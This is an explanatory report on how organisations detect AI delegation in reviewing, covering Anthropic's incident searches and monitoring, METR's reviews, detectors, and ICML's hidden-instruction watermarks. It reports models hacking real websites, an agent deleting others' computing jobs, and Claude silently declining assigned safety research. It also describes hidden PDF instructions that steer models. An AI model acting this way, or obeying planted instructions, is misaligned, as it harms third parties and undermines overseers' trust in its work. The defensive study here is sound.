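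Another search at Anthropic missed an incident because it left out some transcripts. A retrospective review had found that models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 runs of a cybersecurity test, and that they had hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi cites this to question how far the company can rely on noticing misbehaviour. In August 2026, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered more transcripts with internet access that the review had overlooked. They contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

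Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which gives some evidence about how many incidents it misses. The contractor-chat review had no such evidence. But four cases are a small test, and a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

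Anthropic's routine monitoring of its own models has a similar structure. According to thezvi, Claude models screen much of the staff's use of Claude, a second automated stage removes common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. Anthropic has measured some of the misses. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. The monitoring also doesn't cover every employee. One unmonitored employee gave an agent an open-ended task involving sensitive computing resources, and the company noticed only after the agent had deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

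### Models as judges of safety work

As models reach the top scores on existing tests, developers depend more on expert judgement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements. It therefore matters whether models can judge safety work when no test can settle the answer.

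*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and had a chance to revise their scores. The test included only pairs for which they reported strong confidence, 92 in all. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced human researchers.

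Guessing would score 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is unclear whether the model does better than guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, which could be wrong, and choosing a promising proposal is a different task from finding a mistake in a finished safety report. But reviewers currently have little reason to trust a model's answer about whether a line of safety research is worth pursuing.

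Models do much better when they can measure their success. In another Anthropic study from August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception, and their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could try a method, check its score and try again. A reviewer deciding whether a safety argument is sound usually has no such score.

A model may also hold back on safety work without saying so. In one incident from the August report, Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Staff discovered this three days later, when a person read through the notebook, thezvi notes. Thezvi doubts that Claude was wrong to refuse the request, but agrees that it should have refused openly.

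Claude was doing research in this case, so the incident doesn't show that it would review other people's safety work less carefully. Careless reviewing could be harder to notice, though. A reader can see that work is missing from a research notebook, but a weak review may just report no problems, as a careful review would if the work were sound.

### What outside reviewers add

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts or other unpublished material for these reviews, so METR could check more than the company's public conclusions, although Anthropic still decided what to share.

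The most critical of them concerned the company's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It considered the staff survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating all of it.

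METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. An internal reviewer who asked only whether the conclusion was right might have approved the report, but METR also asked whether the report's evidence supported it. This matters because the same weak argument could lead to a false conclusion about a later model.

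METR also published its assessment of the original report, together with an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an appendix on how METR carried out the review and what had changed.

For the August report, Anthropic published a review by Claude. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Claude began by stating the conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful. It then objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly,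 and that the company had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but published the report without fully addressing them because it lacked time.

The review shows that a model can criticise its own developer and find omissions that outsiders would struggle to find without access to internal messages, but it can't show what another Claude model would overlook. Anthropic labelled the review as Claude's, so readers can tell that it isn't an independent opinion. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

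People who assess AI companies from outside also use the companies' models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, published an estimate in July of how much AI had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. According to a note at the top, others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and conclusion, and Claude had checked the mathematics but a second person had not. Readers who want to rely on the estimate therefore know to have someone check the calculations. Without the note, the estimate would have looked like an ordinary outside analysis, even though only Anthropic's own model had checked its mathematics.

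## How undisclosed delegation is detected

Without a note like the one on Kwa's estimate, an organisation has to look for evidence of AI use in the reviewer's work. Researchers and conference organisers have studied the vocabulary of whole collections of reviews, the style of single reviews, and phrases that hidden instructions make an AI include. These methods all need a written review. The credit manager who approved the supplier report left only a signature, so the company would have to rely on records of how the manager worked or how many faults they find.

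### Estimating the share of AI text in many reviews

Models use some words more often than people do. A corpus estimate uses this difference to calculate a single number (α), the share of the text in a set of reviews that came from a model. It requires the reviews and samples of both human and AI writing.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the word "meticulous" appears in 2 percent of sentences by people and 10 percent of sentences by models. In a conference's reviews, it appears in 4 percent of sentences. If the reviews are a mixture of the two kinds of writing, then

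4% = (1 − α) × 2% + α × 10%

which gives an α of 25 percent. Sharma and colleagues used a method by Liang and colleagues that does the same with a whole vocabulary. It assigns each word one probability in human text and another in AI text, ignores word order, and finds the α that makes the observed words most likely. With this method, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at four AI conferences by more than simple edits, according to Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

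The estimate can't identify who used a model. An α of 25 percent could mean that a quarter of the reviewers delegated everything, or that every reviewer had a model rewrite a quarter of the text. The estimate is also very noisy for a single review. In the example, 10,000 sentences would give an α accurate to within about 5 percentage points, but a review of 20 sentences would be estimated at 0 percent AI if "meticulous" never appeared, 38 percent if it appeared once and 100 percent if it appeared twice.

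A full vocabulary reduces this noise but not the effect of personal style. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, note that a reviewer who naturally writes a little like a model would repeatedly face false accusations. They add that people's writing changes, partly because they read AI text. If reviewers pick up words that a model uses often, α will rise even if nobody delegates.

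Sharma and colleagues labeled individual reviews, but only to compare average ratings across thousands of them. A few wrong labels make the comparison less precise, but a single wrong label could ruin a reviewer's reputation if a conference punished the reviewer because of it.

### Classifying a single review

A text classifier takes one document and returns a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Pangram trains its classifier on human texts and on AI texts written to match them closely. The classifier splits a long document into segments and scores each one. The reviews that Saha and colleagues tested averaged about 350 words, and most fit into one segment, so the classifier had little text on which to base a label.

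Older detectors often failed on peer reviews. Saha and colleagues cite an evaluation in which up to 40 percent of fully AI-generated reviews passed as human. The best commercial detectors now do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. Pangram almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. It was also the only detector that could keep false alarms at or below 0.5 percent without missing much AI text.

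Other tests found few false alarms on human-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its rival GPTZero both correctly labelled all 200 human texts, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 percent. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on essays from applicants to a US master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. They found no higher rate of false alarms for international applicants, although earlier research had raised concerns about bias in detectors.

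Results can vary between tools. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 1,000 news articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that Pangram rated as entirely human, although it rated a 300-word section as entirely AI. deBoer says no model wrote or edited any of the essay. This is one person's case, but the section was about as long as a typical peer review.

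An editor without a detector would probably do worse. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have found the AI essay more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged them.

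### How often a flag is right

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that nearly every flag is correct. The answer also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of reviews that a model really generated. If g is that share, d is the share of generated reviews that the detector flags, and f is the share of human reviews that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = (d × g) / (d × g + f × (1 − g))

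The table shows the results for 10,000 reviews, using a hypothetical detector that flags 90 percent of AI-generated reviews and 0.5 percent of human-written ones.

| Reviews that a model generated | Generated reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 40 of 8,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | about 48 of 9,500 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | about 50 of 9,900 | 65% |

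The detector is the same in every row. When generated reviews are rare, there are few to catch but about as many human reviews to misjudge as in the other rows, so about a third of the flags in the last row are false. If an organisation succeeds in discouraging delegation, its detector's flags therefore become less trustworthy.

The relevant base rate is the share of generated reviews among those tested. If an editor runs the detector only on reviews that already look suspicious, that share will be higher and a flag will be more likely to be correct. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) raises the same issue of what a tool's overall accuracy means for a single text, after a writer accused the winner of a literary prize of using an LLM.

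A second detector would help if it falsely flagged different people. If each detector falsely flagged 0.5 percent of human reviews and their errors were independent, both would flag only 1 human review in 40,000. But detectors can share errors, just as reviewers can, since both detectors may mistake unusually formal human writing for AI text.

The figures also go out of date. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, the two suggest continuing regular audits because detectors, models and tools that disguise AI text are in an arms race.

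### Polished writing and delegated judgement

Many conferences let reviewers polish their own text with a model but not delegate the assessment. To test whether conferences can enforce that rule with detectors, Saha and colleagues made reviews with known amounts of human involvement. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand on their main points, or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often each detector labeled reviews "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", in the harder of their two sets.

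| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from a basic request | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| A model wrote it from a detailed request | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Detectors are good at identifying whether a person or a model wrote a review's text, but this is only indirect evidence of who judged the paper. When a model expanded a person's main points, Pangram nearly always classified the result as AI-generated, although much of the assessment came from the person. The models turned about 160 words into 680 and also had the paper, so they probably added some assessments of their own. Because Pangram classifies such mixed reviews as AI-generated, Saha and colleagues think that Emi's count of fully generated reviews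 at ICLR 2026 may include many that people and models produced together.

The false-alarm rate of about 3 percent for polished reviews is also too high for a large conference. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had followed the rules and used a model only for polishing, a 3 percent rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Polished reviews also make flags less reliable. If 1 percent of reviews are generated, 30 percent are human but polished, and the detector wrongly flags 3 percent of the polished ones, the share of correct flags falls from 65 percent in the earlier example to 42 percent.

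The 3 percent figure comes from carefully controlled polishing. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, did not give them the paper, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Without these precautions, the models often added technical points that the reviewer had not made, and Pangram labelled around 20 percent of the reviews as AI. A reviewer who only wanted better grammar could submit a criticism that came from the model. The AI label would then be partly right about the review but misleading about the reviewer's intent.

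*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors flagged AI-edited research abstracts much more often. Neither detector flagged the originals, which dated from 2013 to 2015, but after a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. The difference may come partly from the studies' criteria. The abstract study counted every score above 0.5 as AI, while Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI". In their test, GPTZero labelled about 86 percent of the polished reviews as "mixed", so a conference that punished reviewers for that label would punish most of those who had used AI to polish their reviews.

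A complete ban on LLMs is easier to enforce in one respect than a rule that allows polishing, because a flag on a polished review is no longer a false alarm. But many violations would still go unnoticed, since Pangram labelled about three quarters of the polished reviews as human.

Another approach is to compare opinions as well as wording. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, rely on the tendency of models to make similar points about the same paper, while people make more varied ones. Their method works in four steps:

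1. A model splits the review into separate claims and keeps those that express a judgement, a suggestion or a question.
2. Other models write three reviews of the same paper with the same overall score.
3. The software measures how closely each claim in the original review matches the nearest claim in the AI reviews.
4. A classifier combines these similarities with features of the wording and labels the review as human, human but polished, or fully generated.

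The method misclassified fewer than 3.5 percent of polished human reviews as AI-generated, about the same rate as Saha and colleagues found for Pangram on different reviews. A similar comparison that Saha and colleagues tried with 45 AI reviews of each paper wrongly flagged 4.0 to 8.2 percent of polished reviews and 2 to 4 percent of reviews that people had written alone. Good reviewers sometimes make the same points as a model because the paper has an obvious flaw, so similar opinions alone can't prove delegation.

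### Hidden instructions and the risk of a false accusation

Organisers can avoid judging style by placing a hidden-instruction watermark in the paper. A model given the file reads an instruction to include a certain phrase in its review, but a person reading the page does not see it. If the phrase appears in the submitted review, the reviewer probably gave the paper to a model.

Rao and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test. The organisers make a list of candidate phrases, then choose one at random for each review. In the most successful version, the phrase was an invented citation made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years, which gives 109,989 possibilities.

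The test starts by assuming that a person wrote the review without a model. That person cannot know which citation the organisers chose. If their review begins with one of the 109,989 citations, the chance that it is the chosen one is 1 in 109,989. This holds however the person writes, because the organisers drew the citation at random. A reviewer whose style resembles a model's is therefore no more likely to be falsely accused than anyone else.

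A conference that tests thousands of reviews also needs to control the chance of falsely accusing even one person, called the family-wise error rate. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk equally among the tests. To keep the total at 5 percent across 10,000 reviews, each review could carry a risk of no more than 0.0005 percent. But a match between a review and its citation has a risk of about 0.0009 percent (1 in 109,989), so the organisers could never flag anyone under this correction.

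Rao and colleagues solved this by counting how often the candidate phrases occur in the reviews. A review that contains none of them can't trigger a false alarm, so it doesn't need any share of the permitted risk. If N is the total number of matches between reviews and candidate phrases, and W is the number of candidates, then

chance of even one false accusation ≤ N / W

For example, the researchers examined 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The reviews averaged 0.032 candidate citations each, or about 320 in total. Dividing 320 by 109,989 gives a risk of about 0.3 percent for the entire conference. If the risk is too high, the organisers can exclude common phrases, or reviews that contain many candidates, as long as they do so before seeing which phrase belongs to which review.

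The researchers then added 100 watermarked AI reviews to the real ones. With the risk of any false accusation limited to 1 percent, the test found all 100 and flagged no human reviews. At 0.1 percent, it found 92. The results were the same with 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

The watermark works only if the model follows the instruction. When Rao and colleagues hid the instruction in white text, the invented citation appeared in 98.6 percent of reviews on average, but some other combinations of phrase and hiding method almost never worked. The method also works on research grant proposals, where the citation appeared in 89 percent of AI reviews. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) applies the idea to students' coursework and warns that a missing watermark doesn't prove that the student did the work.

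### What ICML did in 2026

ICML used this approach for its 2026 conference, and Shah and colleagues describe the results in a post they later corrected. The organisers took action only against reviewers working under the ban on LLMs. These reviewers had chosen the ban or said they would accept either policy, and all had explicitly agreed to follow the ban.

The organisers created a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told a model to include both phrases in any review it wrote. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models complied more than 80 percent of the time. The organisers didn't use general text classifiers. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting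 the hidden text.

The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews that broke the ban. These came from 506 reviewers and made up about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. The organisers also deleted every review by the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and removed those reviewers from the reviewer pool.

The heaviest penalty depended on whether the reviewer also had a paper at the conference. According to ICML's description of the 2026 process, each paper must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who assesses other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 held this role for papers still under consideration, and the organisers rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2 percent of submissions. The other 108 had no paper that could be rejected this way. The original post had wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.

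Rejecting a reviewer's paper also penalises any co-authors, who may not have known what the reviewer was doing. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference also keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards and may give it to other conferences or journals that ask.

The organisers later calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review by a person who followed the ban. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would wrongly flag about 50 of every 10,000 human reviews, so the watermark is a much safer basis for serious penalties.

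The calculation covers accidental matches between a human review and the chosen phrases. It doesn't show that all 506 reviewers let a model decide their verdict. Shah and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and that a flag meant only that the reviewer had used an LLM at some point while composing the review. Some reviewers may have formed an opinion first and then asked a model to write it up.

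The organisers also acknowledged that the method is not hard to get around and had been public for nearly the whole review period. They thought it might catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies its answer. The anonymous survey at the same conference supports this, since a much larger share of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM than the watermark caught. Most of those who admitted it had probably used one in ways that left no watermark.

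### Objections to hidden text

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argued that setting a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on.

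A more practical problem is that reviewers may blame authors for the hidden text. Auer found hidden text in a paper, assumed the authors had put it there to manipulate an AI reviewer, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have rejected papers without asking. ICML's 1-in-10,000 figure would not include such errors, because it covers false accusations against reviewers, not authors.

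Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are a "poor mechanism" and that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviewers copying AI text without doing any work. Both may be right, since hidden prompts can catch reviewers who broke a promise but don't reduce the workload that tempted them to break it.

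### Records of the reviewer's work

When a review leaves no text, an organisation can look at how the reviewer worked. An editing log records whether a report appeared all at once or developed over an hour. Text that appears all at once may have come from a model, but the reviewer may also have written it in another program.

Reading time is similarly ambiguous. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment spent less time on tasks where they missed a hidden defect, but a document can stay open while nobody reads it. Knowing which files the credit manager opened would be more informative. If the manager never opened the supplier's accounts and had no other copy, we can conclude without a classifier that the manager didn't check the debt figure against them.

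The finance director could also ask the manager a question that the supplier report doesn't answer, such as which loans fall due after more than a year. A manager who had read the accounts could probably answer if asked soon afterwards, but even an honest reviewer might forget the details within a month. Asking in conversation is a better test than asking by email, because it leaves the manager less time to consult the model again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge questioned the lawyers and learned how they had checked their citations.

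Some reviews contain evidence that anyone can verify, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Saha and colleagues report that conferences usually act on a complaint or a classifier's flag only when they also find evidence of this kind. This practice protects honest reviewers, because a person is unlikely to invent a plausible paper by accident. But such evidence is becoming rarer as models improve, and King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in Claude's reviews.

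### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed in work sent for review to measure whether reviewers find it. Some airport X-ray systems, for example, insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. A company could likewise change a debt figure in some supplier reports before they reach the credit manager, then correct it before anyone relies on the reports.

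One missed error is weak evidence of delegation, because careful people miss errors too. In the experiment where only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw, an organiser who treated every miss as a sign of delegation would have accused almost everyone.

Several seeded errors can better separate careful managers from those who delegate. In a hypothetical case, a careful manager catches 70 percent of these errors and a manager who delegates catches 30 percent.

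| Seeded errors per manager | When the company becomes suspicious | Delegating managers identified | Careful managers wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager misses it | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | The manager catches at most 1 | 53% | 3% |
| 20 | The manager catches at most 9 | 95% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the errors are equally hard to find and that a manager who delegates always does so. The test is also slow and labor-intensive. If each report takes five hours to review properly, reviewing 20 seeded reports takes 100 hours. If one report in ten contains a seeded error and the manager reviews 20 reports a month, collecting 20 results takes ten months.

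The type of error planted can also change the result. The crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most confused digits but missed most errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. A company that planted only typing errors would learn little about whether its managers could recognise short-term debt presented as total debt. It might also fail to catch any managers who delegated the review to a model, since a model may be very good at finding typing errors.

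Seeded errors measure how well someone reviews, not whether they used a model. If the model catches 90 percent of the errors and a careful manager catches 70 percent, a manager who delegates will score higher than one who reviews carefully. This may be an advantage for a company that mainly wants correct reports, because the test identifies weak reviewing whatever its cause.

### A model's verdict in the reviewer's own words

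None of these methods reliably detects a reviewer who gets a verdict from a model but writes the review personally. Suppose the credit manager asks a model whether the supplier report is sound, gets a yes, and then writes three paragraphs explaining the approval. A corpus estimate and a classifier would both correctly count the text as human-written. The planted phrase would probably stay in the model's answer rather than appear in the review. An editing log would record ordinary typing, and the manager might have opened the accounts to find a figure to quote. Seeded errors would reveal a problem only if the model missed more of them than the manager would have.

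Duarte and colleagues' method comes closest to detecting a model's opinions rewritten by a person, because it examines the opinions in a review. But they trained it to recognise only human reviews, human reviews polished by a model, and fully generated reviews. A match between a reviewer's opinions and a model's would also be hard to interpret, since Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI systems independently raise some of the same points as human reviewers. If the review is just a decision to approve, a manager who did the review and one who delegated it may write exactly the same thing.

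Researchers learn about this kind of delegation mostly from reviewers who admit to it. In ICML's anonymous survey, about 15 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The survey could not show how many then described those points in their own words.

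## What organisations can do about it

Organisations can't rely on detection alone, because a reviewer can reword a model's verdict and leave almost no trace. They also need to make delegating reviews to a model less tempting or less harmful. When reviewers delegate, organisations can lose independence (a second judgement with its own errors), accountability (a person who can explain the verdict and answer for it) and accurate records of who judged the work. Most responses restore one of these better than the others.

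| Response | What it mainly restores | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models | Independence | Reviewers break the ban and hide it |
| Disclosure | Honest records | A disclosed verdict is still the model's |
| Official, labelled AI review | Honest records | Human reviewers copy it |
| Person judges before seeing the model's answer | Independence | The person privately asks a model first |
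| Fewer documents per reviewer | Independence | Other documents go unread |
| Named person who must show what they checked | Accountability | The evidence covers only the listed checks |
| Seeded errors | Accountability | Results come slowly and cover only the kinds of fault planted |

### Rules on use

Kim, Deng and colleagues sorted the rules of scientific conferences and journals for 2025 and 2026 into four groups. Some venues, such as the computer-vision conference CVPR, ban LLMs from reviewing. Many, including *Nature* and *PNAS*, allow help with language only. Others, including NeurIPS in 2025, also let reviewers ask a model to explain background concepts. A few, including ICLR in 2026, don't ban any specific kind of help but require disclosure and hold reviewers responsible for the result.

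The stricter rules are often meant to protect confidentiality. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, from a computer-architecture conference, forbids reviewers from using LLMs at all. It argues that even a draft review can reveal unpublished work, and that reviewers must destroy their copies of papers, which is hard to enforce once an AI tool has the text. Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI to improve the language of their reports. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* quotes Elsevier, which tells reviewers not to upload their reports even for this purpose, and Taylor & Francis, which permits it. The US National Institutes of Health, a research funder, barred its reviewers in 2023 from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, also to protect confidentiality.

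These rules protect the document's confidentiality but don't ensure that the reviewer judges it independently. If a company runs a model on its own secure servers, the confidentiality objection largely disappears, but the credit manager can still let the model decide whether to approve the supplier report. A reviewer who asks a public chatbot to correct the grammar may breach confidentiality without delegating any judgement. An organisation that wants independent judgement therefore has to ask for it separately. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum-information conference QIP, lets reviewers use AI if they protect confidential material, disclose the nature and extent of the use to the programme committee, and still read and assess the submission themselves.

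In 2026, ICML offered two review policies, a ban on LLMs and a permissive one. Authors required the ban for 29.4 percent of main-track papers and accepted either policy for the rest. Of the reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2 percent preferred the ban, 33.9 percent preferred the permissive policy and 49.9 percent had no preference. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all their papers. Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while other papers could have reviewers from both groups. Authors who required the ban also had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed.

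The planned comparison of the two policies found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive policy, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and about half of that gap disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. When they compared randomly assigned reviewers of the same paper, the ratings did not differ. Limited help from models therefore seems to have done little harm, but an area chair's rating doesn't show whether a reviewer missed a serious flaw.

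The ban restrained many reviewers even though ICML could catch few of those who broke it. Of the survey respondents who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7 percent cited the rules. Under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action, the hidden-instruction watermark flagged 2.9 percent of reviews, about twice the share under the ban.

People who admitted inappropriate or doubtful AI use often blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Survey respondents disagreed about what to do given the difficulty of enforcement. Some thought only a complete ban made sense, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others said that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors" and wanted conferences to judge the quality of reviews instead.

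ICLR's 2026 policy required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, even for grammar, and held them responsible for any false claims the model introduced. Reviewers who broke these rules could have all their own papers rejected. After complaints about generated reviews, ICLR said it would use detectors only to select reviews for senior researchers to examine, and would penalise reviewers for faults such as false claims or invented references. A reviewer who submitted a generated review with no obvious errors could therefore avoid a penalty.

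The conference has since tightened the rule for 2027. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM for any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior organisers can compare it with the final review. They may treat a substantial mismatch, or an original assessment that an AI wrote, as misrepresentation. The rule would expose a reviewer whose criticisms appeared only after a model suggested them, but only if the reviewer admitted using the model. Reviewers who hide their use avoid the extra paperwork, so the rule also gives them a new reason not to disclose it.

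### An official AI review

An organisation can also run the AI review itself. AAAI lets its reviewers use tools to improve wording but not to generate content. In 2026, however, it generated an AI review for every paper that reached full review. Editors, authors and reviewers could identify this review as AI-generated. It contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), a model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier research. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each.

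Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. But they also thought the AI reviews emphasised minor issues more (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors (by 0.22). 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI, so their ratings may partly reflect their general views about AI.

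Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Nearly half (46.6 percent) agreed the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments about the pilot, the most common complaint was the AI's weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

An official AI review makes a secret one less useful. The editor already has a model's criticisms, so a reviewer who submits similar ones adds little and may attract suspicion. The official review is also likely to be more thorough, since a busy reviewer is more likely to ask a model for a review just once. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. Their system found 63.9 percent of the errors, while a single request for a review found 42.9 percent. Real errors may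 be harder for a model to find than ones a model planted.

But reviewers who delegate mainly want to save time, and an official AI review gives them one to copy without asking a model. Conscientious reviewers may also stop looking for weaknesses once they have read the ones it lists. Only 13.8 percent of the AAAI committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. However, people don't always notice such influence, and the pilot had no comparison group without AI reviews.

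AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, plans to limit this influence through timing. Every 2027 submission will receive an AI review of its factual correctness, but AISTATS says human reviewers won't see it while they write their own. The AI review will not assess novelty or significance, where AAAI's respondents found the technology weakest. AISTATS also tells its organisers to count suspected LLM-generated reviews as missing and make sure every paper still has three good reviews. This replaces the lost human judgement instead of only punishing the reviewer who failed to supply it, but it depends on someone recognising a generated review.

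ICML's reviewers and organisers are divided over whether to follow AAAI. Of 1,457 survey respondents, 53.9 percent supported a trial of labelled AI reviews, though most of these supporters wanted it only for authors who opt in. Another 29.9 percent opposed any such reviews.

### Who judges first

AISTATS's timing rule is part of a more general human-first protocol:

1. A person reviews the work and records a dated judgement with reasons.
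2. A model reviews the same work and its sources without seeing that judgement.
3. The person compares the two, checks each difference against the sources, and records what changed and why.

For the supplier report, the credit manager would first open the accounts and write down what they show about the debt. The manager would not give the model this note, so the model's review can't simply copy it. If the note gives 14 million euros and the model marks 4 million as correct, the manager has to return to the accounts before approving either figure.

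In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate, since they may hold on to a wrong first answer. That risk is a good reason to make the third step compulsory.

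In 2025, ICLR tested an AI tool that suggested improvements to reviews people had already written. According to Kim and colleagues, a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews found that 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their text. Their reviews became longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' experience of the tool and found a tension between greater efficiency and worries about fairness and accountability. The randomised study compared advice with no advice, so it can't show whether the same suggestions would have done more harm if reviewers had seen them before writing.

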